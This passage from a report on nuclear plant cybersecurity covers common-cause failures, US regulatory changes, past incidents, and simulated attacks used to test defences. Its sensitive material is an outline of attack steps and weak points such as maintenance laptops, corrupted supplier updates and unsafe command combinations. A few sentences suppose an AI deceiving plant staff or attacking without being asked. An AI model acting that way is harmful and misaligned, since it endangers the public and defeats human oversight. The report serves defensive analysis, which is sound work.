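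Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the four channels has a 1% chance of failing to respond when it should. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail together, blocking the trip, is about 4 in a million. But if one failure in twenty comes from a fault that affects all four channels, the chance of a blocked trip is about 1 in 2,000, more than a hundred times higher. Almost all of that comes from the shared fault, so adding a fifth or sixth channel with the same fault would hardly change it.

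### One fault in four channels

A common-cause failure does not have to involve a computer. In 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers that should have cut the current to the control rods stuck because of poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The manual switch worked because it also triggered a second mechanism in the breakers that the automatic signal did not use.

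Software makes shared faults harder to rule out. Four analogue channels wear out at different times, but four digital channels that run the same program contain the same mistakes. If an unusual combination of readings makes the program fail in one channel, it may fail in all four at once. Testing can't remove this risk entirely, because engineers can't try every combination of inputs.

A deliberate attack weakens the protection further. The 4 in a million above applies to failures that happen by chance, but an attacker who has found a flaw in one channel can use it against the others. The attacker still has to reach each channel, and designers keep the channels physically and electrically separate. The weak point is whatever the channels share, such as the workstation engineers use to program them or the supplier of their updates. At the Saudi refinery, the intruders reached the safety controllers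 through such a workstation.

Designers therefore add diverse backups, meaning equipment that does the same job in a different way. A common one is a second, simpler system, built by different people from different hardware, that can trip the reactor or start the auxiliary pumps if the main protection system does not. Some plants build it from analogue circuits or relays that run no software, so malware cannot infect it. Other protections use no electronics, such as spring-loaded valves that open when the pressure gets too high, or tanks of water under compressed gas that empty into the reactor when its pressure drops.

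These backups have limits. A diverse system often starts the same pumps as the main one, so it can't help if those pumps have no power. Manual controls depend on operators knowing when to use them, and those at Three Mile Island had working pumps but misjudged what the reactor needed. An attacker would therefore gain most from a fault in something many cooling systems share, above all the electricity supply. This is also the best-defended part of the design, since the generators, batteries and steam-driven pump would all have to fail.

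### The rules for plant computers

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and sets their security rules. Its main rule on computers, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.54 in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations), requires plants to protect the computers behind their safety, security and emergency functions, and any support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. Plants must identify these computers, defend them in several layers, evaluate every change to them before making it, and be able to detect an attack and recover from it. The NRC approves each plant's overall plan and periodically inspects the detailed procedures.

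The support systems matter because the Fukushima accident began when one of them, the electricity supply, failed. According to Mondaq's *NRC Issues Guidance Update To Cybersecurity Programs For Nuclear Power Reactors*, the NRC decided in 2010 that its cybersecurity rule also covers equipment outside the reactor systems, such as parts of the turbine side, if that equipment affects radiological safety. In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked the NRC to narrow the rule so that it chiefly covered digital equipment that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC refused, according to its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

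The rule requires protection only up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's definition of the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes this threat as focused on non-state actors. The people behind Stuxnet and Triton almost certainly worked for states. Meeting the rule therefore doesn't show that a plant can stop a state's hackers, though it may be able to.

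The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), also called Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes one acceptable way to comply, though plants may follow an industry guide instead. The NRC revised its guide in 2023 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*. According to Mondaq's account of the draft, the changes drew on inspections and on attacks in the United States and abroad.

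The guide recommends dividing the plant's computers into security levels. Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* lists five. Safety and security equipment is at the innermost level, the office network is further out, and the internet is outermost. One-way gateways between the inner levels let managers and engineers see the plant's readings from outside.

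This arrangement blocks remote attackers at the second of the six steps, crossing to the control network. An AI agent in the plant's office network might read the reactor's temperatures, which would help it understand the process, but it could not send a command through the gateway. Malware that someone carried inside would have to work without further instructions, as Stuxnet did.

The IAEA similarly recommends that operators group computers into zones and give the strictest protection to those whose failure would do the most harm. National governments decide how to apply this guidance. Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer (2024), in *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, found that standards vary with the awareness and capacity of each government or operator. *Cyberattacks on Nuclear Power Plants*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says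 that 20 of the 47 countries in the group's 2016 index had no regulations on computer security at nuclear facilities. The index covered countries with weapons-usable material or with facilities vulnerable to sabotage, and some of the 20 may have adopted rules since.

### What US reform changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations, including its security rules, and reduce "unnecessary burdens". The order did not itself change 10 CFR 73.54. As of July 2026, that rule had not changed since 2015 and still applied to existing plants.

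One new computer rule did take effect, for plants that choose a new licensing route called Part 53. The NRC published the final version in March 2026, under a law that predates the order. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* ties protection to consequences. A plant using the new rule must protect the digital functions that prevent a release that would exceed set radiation doses off the site, and those its physical security needs. This lets a plant protect less if its reactor could not release much radiation. It also makes the analysis of possible attacks more important, because a designer who underestimates what an attack could do may leave a computer unprotected.

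The larger changes are still proposals. In June 2026, the NRC proposed letting new applicants under the older licensing routes use the consequence-based rule too. The proposal would also cut about 19% of the security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC says concern general computer hygiene more than safety and security. Whether the cuts would weaken protection depends on which controls are removed, because an ordinary-looking measure, such as limiting who can log in to an engineering workstation, can protect all four channels of a safety system.

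The proposal would also end the separate system for reporting cyber attacks and have plants use their existing safety and security reports instead. No plant has ever made a report under the separate system, but this is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because the NRC says plants have been using the other reports.

The proposal would also change what physical security has to achieve. Plants must now protect against significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC would instead require them to prevent releases that exceed set radiation doses, partly because "core damage" means little for some new designs. If a core melted inside an intact containment, as at Three Mile Island, the plant might not violate the new standard. That would fit a rule about public health, but plants would depend more on the containment to prevent a release.

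The NRC presents the whole package as a modern framework that focuses on credible risks while keeping strong protections. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists says the package would leave plants more vulnerable to attacks that could cause meltdowns. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 11 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

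Other reforms affect computers less directly. Since April 2026, requests for exemptions from cybersecurity requirements generally no longer trigger an environmental assessment, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. They still need the NRC's approval. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported a broader overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

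The NRC may also have fewer experienced people to enforce whichever rules it keeps. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. An NRC commissioner told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC checks most of a plant's computer-security procedures by inspection, so losing experienced inspectors could weaken protection even if the rule stays the same.

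Outside review may shrink as well. The NRC revised Regulatory Guide 5.71 in 2023 partly in response to a letter from the chairman of its expert committee on reactor safety, according to Gavrilas's *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that a new rule would limit that committee mainly to the reviews the law requires, which would not cover threat assessment or physical security. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless it attracts significant objections.

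### What isolation leaves open

People regularly carry data around the one-way gateways to update software and to test and adjust equipment. Dias and colleagues list portable storage devices, old software that no longer receives updates, and connections to unprotected networks among the sector's weaknesses. They also say the industry came late to computer security because many people thought its strong physical security and unusual control software already took care of the problem.

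A maintenance laptop is a particular risk because technicians use it to change the equipment it connects to. If the laptop is infected, the technician who connects it gives the malware access that a remote intruder could not get. Plants can scan memory sticks and keep certain laptops only for use inside the plant, but a scan may miss new malware, and the person who carries it in may not know it is there, as at Natanz.

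A supplier could unknowingly send out a corrupted update, and engineers may then install it themselves in all four channels of a protection system. A careful plant would test the update first and install it in one channel at a time, which helps if the fault shows up quickly. But malicious code set to activate later could pass the test and reach every channel. The main protection against this is a diverse backup from a different supplier, which the update would not affect.

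Insiders already have some of the access that an outside attacker lacks, and may know how the plant works. Plants check their employees' backgrounds, restrict entry to important rooms and watch for unusual behaviour. The NRC's 2026 proposal would relax some of these measures. Contractors' and vendors' access programmes would be audited every two years instead of every year, and the repeat check of employees' credit histories would be dropped. The NRC argues that criminal-record checks and observation by colleagues find problems more effectively.

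An AI could try to exploit any of these gaps by deceiving people, and Dias and colleagues expect AI-assisted programming to make hacking easier for more criminals. Both would help an intruder get past the gateway, but the intruder would still face the backup pumps and the people in the control room.

### Chatham House and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Writing for Chatham House, Dias and colleagues conclude that there is "only a small possibility" of a cyber attack leading to a meltdown or a significant release of radiation, because plants have redundant safety features such as backups for cooling. In 2015, the think tank had similarly called the risk of a radiation release worrying "even if remote", according to Motherboard's *New report civilian nuclear facilities are just begging to be hacked*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a much starker warning in a report quoted by OODA Loop,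 that reactor cooling systems "could be deliberately disabled, resulting in a Fukushima-like disaster".

The two statements can both be true, since the first concerns how likely a meltdown is and the second whether one is possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is right to focus on cooling. Even after a reactor has tripped normally, decay heat could melt its core if an attacker made all of its cooling fail for long enough. But the quoted warning doesn't distinguish between disabling one cooling system and disabling all of them. If an intruder switches off the main pumps, the auxiliary pumps should start. If those don't start, the steam-driven pump remains, and workers may be able to run it by hand.

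The tsunami at Fukushima ruined generators and switchgear, and workers could not repair them in time. A command that switches off a pump, by contrast, leaves it intact, so workers can restart it once they understand what happened. To match the flood, a cyberattack would have to break equipment or keep workers from using it for hours. Stuxnet shows that software can break machines, but it wore down delicate centrifuges over months. A plant's emergency pumps and generators are switched off most of the time, so software would have less opportunity to wear them down.

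Chatham House's judgement fits these mechanisms better, although the report defends it only briefly. Its source for the redundant safety features is a general page on reactor safety from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, and the page does not analyse how an attack might defeat those features. Redundancy supports the judgement strongly when the backups fail independently, but less strongly at a plant where one digital platform controls the main cooling systems and their backups, or where the diverse systems share a supplier with the systems they are meant to replace. The judgement is therefore more convincing for a plant with analogue or manual backups than for nuclear plants in general.

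It also assumes that enough people are free to respond. Dias and colleagues warn that combined physical and cyber attacks in wartime could overwhelm a small operating staff, and they point to the reduced workforce at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant under Russian occupation. Fighting can cut a plant off from the grid, damage its generators and keep workers away from the pumps. A cyber attack at the same time would then have fewer backups to defeat, and false readings could delay the few people still able to act.

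## Computer faults and intrusions at working nuclear plants

Computer faults and intrusions have affected nuclear sites several times since 2003. No reactor lost cooling in any of the six cases below. Two reactors shut down, both because of accidental faults.

| Site and year | What happened | How far along the six steps | Effect on the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, US, 2003 | Untargeted worm | Step 2, crossing to the plant's network | None, as it held no fuel |
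| Browns Ferry, US, 2006 | Network fault | No intruder, but the same effect as step 4 | Operators shut it down |
| Hatch, US, 2008 | Software update | No intruder, but data crossed as in step 2 | Automatic shutdown |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014 | Theft of documents | Step 1, with files useful for step 3 | None |
| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | Spyware | Step 1 | None |
| National Centre for Nuclear Research, Poland, 2026 | Attempted break-in | Failed at step 1 | None |

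### A worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer exploited a flaw in a Microsoft database program and sent itself to random addresses, so it reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by chance.

FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had a firewall that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software had a separate line that joined the company's network behind the firewall (NRC, 2003). The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, came in over that line and spread to the plant's own network. FirstEnergy put a firewall between its corporate and plant networks only after the infection.

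FirstEnergy had missed two chances to prevent this. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. In February 2002, the NRC had warned plants about outside connections that bypass their defences. The company's IT staff dealt with that warning but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers how they had handled it.

Copies of the worm flooded the network until the plant's computers could no longer communicate. At 4:50 p.m., the operators lost the safety parameter display, a screen that brings together the most important readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for just over six hours. The NRC said these losses burdened the operators but did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported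 that the display had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect.

The reactor had been shut for almost a year, and workers had removed its fuel, so there was no core to melt. The fuel still needed cooling in storage, but much less. The decay-heat formula puts the heat from a 3,000 MW reactor's fuel at roughly 1 MW eleven months after shutdown, compared with 30 MW after one hour.

In a press release, the NRC (2003) said that neither of the lost systems affects a plant's safe operation, and that its rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data out. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Edward Markey, a member of Congress, suggested that plants have these displays because of the monitoring failures at Three Mile Island, and asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running. He warned that future computer worms would also attack plants with fuel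 in their reactors (Markey, 2003).

Markey was right that the timing was lucky. If the reactor had been running, the operators would have had to work from the backup and the separate instruments on their panels, which is slower and makes mistakes more likely. But the automatic protection would still have worked, and operators who know a display has failed can check other instruments. A display that shows false readings, as at Natanz, is more dangerous because operators have no reason to check anything else.

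### Failed pump controllers at Browns Ferry

At 11:05 a.m. on 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of Browns Ferry, a boiling water reactor plant in Alabama. These pumps drive water through the core faster than it would flow by itself. Without them, the reactor is briefly at high power with low flow, and the boiling can become unstable and make the power swing up and down. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as the plant's procedures required.

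A frequency converter, the kind of device that Stuxnet attacked, set the speed of each pump. Investigators found that the converters' controllers had stopped responding. A PLC that ran part of the plant's water-purification system had failed at the same moment, and all these devices shared one network. In a notice to other plants, the NRC (2007) reported that the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, attributed the failures to excessive traffic on that network. Each device on such a network has to read every message sent to all of them, including those it has no use for, and too many can make it freeze. Tests at the plant confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to freeze the pump controllers.

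Nobody established where the traffic came from. The Register (2007) named the PLC as the apparent source, but its maker thought the PLC's failure was probably another symptom. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist who advised on the case, suspected faulty networking code in the plant's controllers, according to IT World Canada.

Two congressmen asked whether someone outside the plant could have sent the traffic. The NRC's chairman replied in a letter (NRC, 2007) that the agency and the plant's owner had ruled this out, because nobody could reach the controllers remotely and the way the equipment failed did not fit an outside cause. He added that reviewers had found no evidence of outside influence. The lack of remote access is a good reason to rule out an intruder on the internet but a weaker reason to rule out malware on a technician's laptop, though nobody reported any sign of that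 either.

The reactor never lost its cooling. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2006* (2006), all the control rods went in and the normal feedwater system kept supplying water. Steam carried the decay heat away through valves that bypass the turbine. The water level in the reactor fell enough to trigger some automatic protections, as designed, and the feedwater system then brought it back to normal. Byres called the event serious but nowhere near a meltdown. A meltdown would have required the feedwater system to fail, and then the emergency pumps as well.

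The event report gives the reactor's initial power as 100%, while the chairman's letter says the operators shut it down from 40%. Both figures may be right, because when the flow drops, more of the water in the core turns to steam, which lowers the power before the rods go in.

An intruder who got onto that network could probably have stopped both pumps by flooding it with traffic. This would have achieved the fourth of the six steps, issuing commands that matter, with hardly any of the third, understanding the process. So a crude attack might be enough to shut down a reactor with a network like this one. The NRC warned in its notice that the danger in a similar event would depend on which devices shared the network, and the same is true of an attack. If the feedwater controls had been on the network and equally sensitive, the same traffic might have stopped the feedwater too, a common-cause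 failure. The emergency systems should still have worked, because the NRC requires them to be designed so that credible failures elsewhere can't disable them.

The Tennessee Valley Authority disconnected the pump controllers from the network at Units 2 and 3. It then developed a firewall to limit the traffic that could reach such devices.

### A software update at Hatch

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems responded to the missing values as if the plant's cooling water had dropped, and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident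 Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Washington Post).

The water had not actually fallen, so the plant kept its cooling, though it lost two days of electricity. Its protection system had responded safely to bad data. The greater worry is that an office computer could change data on a control system. An intruder on the business network might have used the same connection to cross into the control system, as the second step requires. A one-way gateway would have prevented the reset, but in 2007 the NRC was still writing its rule on plant computers.

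### Stolen documents, spyware and a blocked attack

In December 2014, hackers published reactor drawings and manuals stolen from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, the company that runs South Korea's nuclear plants. They demanded that it shut down three reactors by Christmas and threatened to destroy them if it refused. The company kept the reactors running, and no damage followed. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it.

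The company said the hackers had taken no critical data, and there is no public evidence that they reached a control system. But drawings and manuals help with the third step, as they did for Stuxnet's developers. The Korean case shows that an intruder can obtain some of them without access to a plant's controls.

Investigators found spyware in the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant in 2019. According to NDTV, the malware was for surveillance and data collection, and it did not affect the control systems because they are on a separate network. NDTV concludes that isolation is not foolproof, which Natanz illustrates well. Kudankulam is a poor example because the malware stayed on the administrative network.

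Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV in 2026, "There has been hacking of nuclear power plants", and said the agency was helping countries to prevent it. In the published remarks, he did not name the plants or say how far the hackers got. His remarks confirm that intrusions happen, but he could have been referring to spyware on an office network or to something much worse, so they do not show that anyone has reached a reactor's controls.

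The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, described AI as a tool that nuclear plants, including India's, already use a lot in design, safety and "a number of operations". His agency also uses AI to help check nuclear sites, always with human experts reviewing the results, because it can't hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor opens. The article's warning that AI could speed up reconnaissance and produce malware that adapts to its target is NDTV's own. However, NDTV says the IAEA also recognises that AI in nuclear systems brings new weaknesses, such as manipulated data.

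Grossi's remarks are relevant to the possibility that owners hand control to an AI, but he did not say which operations he meant. An AI that helped design a plant would have no direct way to operate it, while one that adjusted equipment might.

In March 2026, Poland's National Centre for Nuclear Research announced that it had blocked an attack on its IT systems. Help Net Security's *Hackers tried to breach Poland’s nuclear research centre* (2026) reported that the intruders compromised nothing and that the centre's research reactor, MARIA, kept running at full power. MARIA produces about a hundredth as much heat as a large power reactor, so it has far less decay heat to remove.

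TechRadar's *Poland blocks cyberattack that targeted nuclear research facility* notes that Poland's nuclear research centre did not disclose the method of attack. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that the attackers had targeted servers, that the operation was not large, and that no data had leaked. Digi24's *Polonia blochează un atac cibernetic asupra centrului nuclear* reports that the first traces led to Iran, but that he warned this could be camouflage. The attempt failed at the first step, so it provides little evidence of how well the reactor's own controls would have held up.

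### Why the absence of a release is weak evidence

No publicly known cyber attack has caused a nuclear plant to release radiation. This offers little reassurance, because few, if any, capable attackers are known to have tried. Slammer hit Davis-Besse at random, the incidents at Browns Ferry and Hatch were accidents, and the spyware at Kudankulam was there to collect information. The Korean hackers threatened to destroy reactors, but there is no public evidence that they had the means to do so.

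None of the six cases is a confirmed attempt to melt a core, and even a series of failed attempts would not rule out a substantial chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten capable groups had each tried and failed. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Ten failures would therefore be only moderately strong evidence against a success rate of about one in four.

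States with the skill for such an attack have had strong reasons not to try. They might face military retaliation, and fallout could drift over their own territory or an ally's. A spy service also gains more from reading a plant's files than from wrecking the plant. If restraint explains part of the record, the record is weaker evidence of what would happen if a group without those reasons, or an AI acting without being asked, had the same skill.

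Some intrusions have probably also gone unreported. The NRC published its notice on Davis-Besse seven months after the infection. CBS News reported that the agency had heard about the infection informally and that FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged its effects. Secrecy is much less likely to explain the lack of a known radiation release caused by a computer, because monitors in other countries can detect a large release, as Swedish monitors did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Investigators might still take a long time to learn that a computer had caused it.

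Defences have also changed since the older cases. Many US plants now have a one-way gateway in the path of a worm like Slammer. But some plants have replaced analogue equipment with digital systems, which gives an intruder who gets past the gateway more to attack.

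## Simulated attacks on reactors and designs with more automation

No one is publicly known to have tried to melt a reactor core through its computers, so researchers try it on simulated plants. They can send commands that no operator would allow at a working plant, then reset the simulation and try again. Researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have also falsified data from a real reactor, which produces only about as much heat as four electric kettles.

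### The Asherah simulator

The IAEA supported the development of Asherah, a simulated nuclear plant that lets researchers study cyber attacks without endangering a real plant or disclosing sensitive information about it. The University of São Paulo maintains it. Asherah models a pressurised water reactor that produces 2,772 MW of heat, loosely based on Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which is next to the unit that melted in 1979. According to Busquim e Silva, one of its developers, a plant with two coolant loops was simpler to model than a larger one and still had most of the features that matter for security.

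Researchers can have real PLCs control Asherah's simulated process, which is called a hardware-in-the-loop test, but doing this for a whole plant would be expensive. *Automated Cyber Security Testing Platform for Industrial Control Systems* (Hahn, Sandoval and colleagues, 2021) describes a plant control network built instead from 62 virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software, at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Most of the virtual machines each represented one sensor or actuator (a device that acts on the plant, such as a pump or valve). At that stage, only one simulated PLC, which ran a coolant pump, was controlling the simulated reactor.

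A newer Sandia program called ARCADE assumes that the attacker can already send commands to the plant's equipment and simulates the physical effects of those commands, so it starts at the fourth of the six steps. *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* (Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on Asherah, which has 35 actuators. ARCADE drove each actuator to its lower limit and, in a separate run, to its upper limit. Of these 70 single commands, 17 pushed some measurement in the plant past a safety limit.

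ARCADE then tried the 53 harmless commands in pairs, leaving out 20 pairs that would send the same actuator in both directions at once. In 493 of the remaining 1,358 pairs, more than a third, the plant passed a limit even though neither command had caused trouble alone. The whole search took a small server about 48 hours.

The limits behind these numbers covered the whole plant, and many concerned equipment such as the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. A broken condenser can stop a plant from selling electricity for a long time without threatening the fuel. Some runs did pass the fuel temperature limit, and almost all of the commands that mattered in those runs went to equipment on the reactor side of the plant.

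Even those runs don't show that a real core would have melted. In one, the reactor's cooling water reached an average of 407°C, a hundred degrees above its limit. A real plant's protection system should trip the reactor long before that. Hahn and colleagues point out that stopping the coolant pumps at full power puts Asherah's fuel at risk, but real pressurised water reactors trip automatically when the coolant flow drops, so an attacker would have to block that trip as well. Hahn (2026) cautions in *Analytic Solutions to Determining Cyber Threat Risk* that Asherah is not a qualified plant simulator and lacks some of a real plant's controllers and alarms. The trial is therefore better evidence about which equipment needs protecting than about how a real plant would respond. It had also not yet measured how much time staff would have to act.

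In the simulation, opening the relief valve on the reactor's cooling system was enough by itself to cause harm, much as the stuck valve did at Three Mile Island. As a simple fix, Sandia added a rupture disc to the simulated pipe. The disc is a thin metal plate that bursts only when the pressure is actually too high. An attacker could still command the valve to open, but no water would escape, and the attack failed when the test was repeated. Hahn warns that the disc might not suit the way a real plant needs to use the valve, since it can't close again once it bursts.

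*Estimation of the time for steam generator trip* (2022) used a simulator of a pressurised water reactor to estimate how long operators would have to respond to falsified steam generator signals before the reactor tripped. The false signals triggered the reactor's protection system, so the attack would have caused a shutdown.

*Dynamic event tree analysis of a severe accident sequence* (2023) examined a more dangerous case. Its simulated boiling water reactor had already shut down but was still hot. An attack on the instruments led to the loss of the cooling systems, and the water fell below the top of the fuel. For attacks at different times, the study calculated how late cooling could be restored and still save the core. It assumed the attack would get into the instruments, so it does not show how likely that is. But it supports the view that even after a successful shutdown, an attack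 can leave the repair crew limited time to restore cooling before the core is damaged.

### False data at Purdue's PUR-1

Purdue University's reactor, PUR-1, sits in a pool of water and may produce up to 10 kilowatts of heat, about a 300,000th of what a large power reactor produces. An hour after shutdown, its decay heat would be at most about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Purdue's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes PUR-1 as the only all-digital reactor that the NRC has licensed. Other US reactors mostly use digital technology for sensors rather than controls. PUR-1 is a good place to study attacks because its equipment resembles what future plants may use and its core can do little harm.

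Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture*, tested whether machine learning could recognise an attack on PUR-1 in which an operator presses the trip button, nothing happens, and an intruder hides the failure with false readings. They simulated the attack by editing recordings of normal operation to show a button press that had no effect. They then replaced up to three of the readings that operators watch most closely with readings from ordinary trips, so that the reactor seemed to have shut down.

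They also flooded the network link to a monitoring workstation in another room. Traffic rose from its usual 30 packets a second to 24,000, but the flood did not directly affect the readings from the reactor. None of these tests put the reactor's protections or fuel limits at risk, so they are evidence about detecting an attack but not about surviving one.

The detector's first stage checked whether the plant was behaving normally, the second whether someone was flooding the network, and the third whether an abnormal state came from false data or an ordinary fault. The detector made almost no errors on the kinds of attack it had trained on. The first stage missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal samples and raised no false alarms.

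Dahm and colleagues then falsified readings that had been genuine in all the training data. The first stage missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal samples, nearly a quarter. The last stage labelled all 7,522 samples it received as false data, and was wrong about 5,981 of them. Such errors could lead operators to look for a hacker while an ordinary fault got worse. A real intruder has no reason to use only attacks from the training data, and an AI system might generate new ones easily. The study also assumed that the intruder couldn't tamper with the detector itself.

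Purdue researchers have also replayed old PUR-1 readings in place of current ones, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes this work and notes that most research in the field relies on nearly perfect simulated data, whereas a real reactor's data has noise and gaps. A detector trained only on clean data might mistake an electrical glitch for an attack.

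*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a much cruder falsification on a simulated plant. The researchers changed a cooling-water temperature reading from about 15°C to 200°C, which turned the sensor bright red on a virtual copy of the plant. An operator would notice that at once. The Purdue tests are a better guide to what a careful intruder would do, because they used readings from a real reactor.

### Event trees and a single attacker

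A simulation shows what follows from a particular attack, so to judge the overall danger to a plant, engineers have to decide which attacks to simulate and how much weight to give each one. For accidents, they usually use probabilistic risk assessment, often with event trees. An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each protection that could stop it, depending on whether the protection works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome.

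The table follows the worst branch of a small tree for a pressurised water reactor. All the figures are invented.

| Event | Independent failures | One attacker disables everything | The attacker can't reach the steam-driven pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal water pumps stop | 1 in 10 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Electric backup pumps fail | 1 in 100 | Certain | Certain |
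| Steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 20 | Certain | 1 in 20 |
| Crew doesn't restore cooling in time | 1 in 10 | Certain | 1 in 2 |
| Core damage | 1 in 200,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 40,000 per year |

If failures are independent, core damage requires all four events to happen by chance. Multiplying 1/10 by 1/100, 1/20 and 1/10 gives one core accident in 200,000 years. In the next column, one attacker stops the normal pumps and the backups and keeps the crew from repairing anything. The backups no longer reduce the risk, so the chance of core damage equals the chance of the attack. Core damage is therefore 200 times more likely than with independent failures, even though the attack is a hundred times rarer than an ordinary pump failure.

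The last column assumes that workers can run the steam-driven pump by hand and that the attacker can't interfere with it. If that pump fails, the crew still has only an even chance of restoring cooling, because false readings confuse them. With this pump and a crew that can still act, core damage is 40 times less likely than when the attacker controls everything.

Real risk assessments allow for common-cause failures, but mostly among similar machines, such as two pumps of the same make. They don't usually assume that one cause will disable different kinds of machines and also mislead the operators. The figure for the attack itself is a greater weakness. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from thousands of tests, but no such record exists for attackers, who might also wait until a backup pump is out of service for maintenance. If AI made capable attacks ten times as common, the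 totals in the last two columns would rise tenfold, while the total for independent failures would not change.

An ordinary event tree also ignores timing, so it treats a pump that comes back after one hour the same as one that comes back after ten, even though the core may survive only the shorter delay. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Power Plant Cyber Security Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Analysis* (2017) proposed studying attacks in which the timing of each action matters, together with how hard each would be to carry out. The boiling water reactor study also used a dynamic event tree, which accounts for timing but still requires someone to supply the probabilities.

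### Starting from the command or from the consequence

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, identifies commands that could be unsafe even if every machine works as designed. It doesn't use probabilities, and it sorts the commands into four kinds. For the water tank described earlier, an example of each would be starting the pump when the tank is full, failing to stop it when the water is high, stopping it too late, and holding a drain valve open too long. The method is well suited to analyzing cyber attacks because an intruder's command can do harm without breaking anything first.

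Normally, people who know the plant have to imagine when a command would be dangerous. ARCADE tries to automate this, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly. In Hahn's example, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five unsafe commands from a hundred. At the speed of the trial on Asherah, the same server would need about 300 years to run them all.

ARCADE therefore concentrates on the commands that disturb the plant most. It also predicts the effect of a pair of commands by adding the disturbances each caused alone. This could miss commands that hardly matter separately but are dangerous together, for instance because one disables the protection against the other.

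The trial of ARCADE on Asherah covered only one of the four kinds of unsafe command, with at most two commands at a time, though a patient intruder could use more. Hahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that ARCADE found every accident sequence in Asherah within the period they simulated. They plan to compare ARCADE's results with exhaustive searches on several newer reactor designs, which would be a much better test.

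Idaho National Laboratory, another US government research centre, works in the opposite direction, from the consequence back to the computer. Its *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. The laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) describes the first of four phases, in which a team decides which events would do the organisation the most harm. The later phases trace the systems each event depends on, work out how an attacker could cause it, and look for ways to prevent it.

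The best outcome is a physical change that removes the consequence whatever the computers do, such as the rupture disc on Asherah or the float switch on the water tank. This approach avoids having to estimate how likely an attack is. It also keeps working as AI gets better at hacking, because hacking does not change when a metal disc bursts. But it can't protect against an event that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't help an owner decide whether a very unlikely disaster deserves more money than a likely nuisance, which is what event trees are for.

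### Small reactors with fewer staff

Several companies want to build small modular reactors, which factories would make in sections, and even smaller microreactors. Lusk (2026), in Idaho National Laboratory's article *How Hollywood-Style “Break in” Rooms Are Securing the Future of Nuclear*, says these plants are meant to be cheaper to run partly because they use more automation and smaller crews. Each operator would control more of the plant, and owners would rely more on remote access and foreign suppliers. Mason Rice of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told News From The States that small modular reactors will probably have more communication channels than today's plants.

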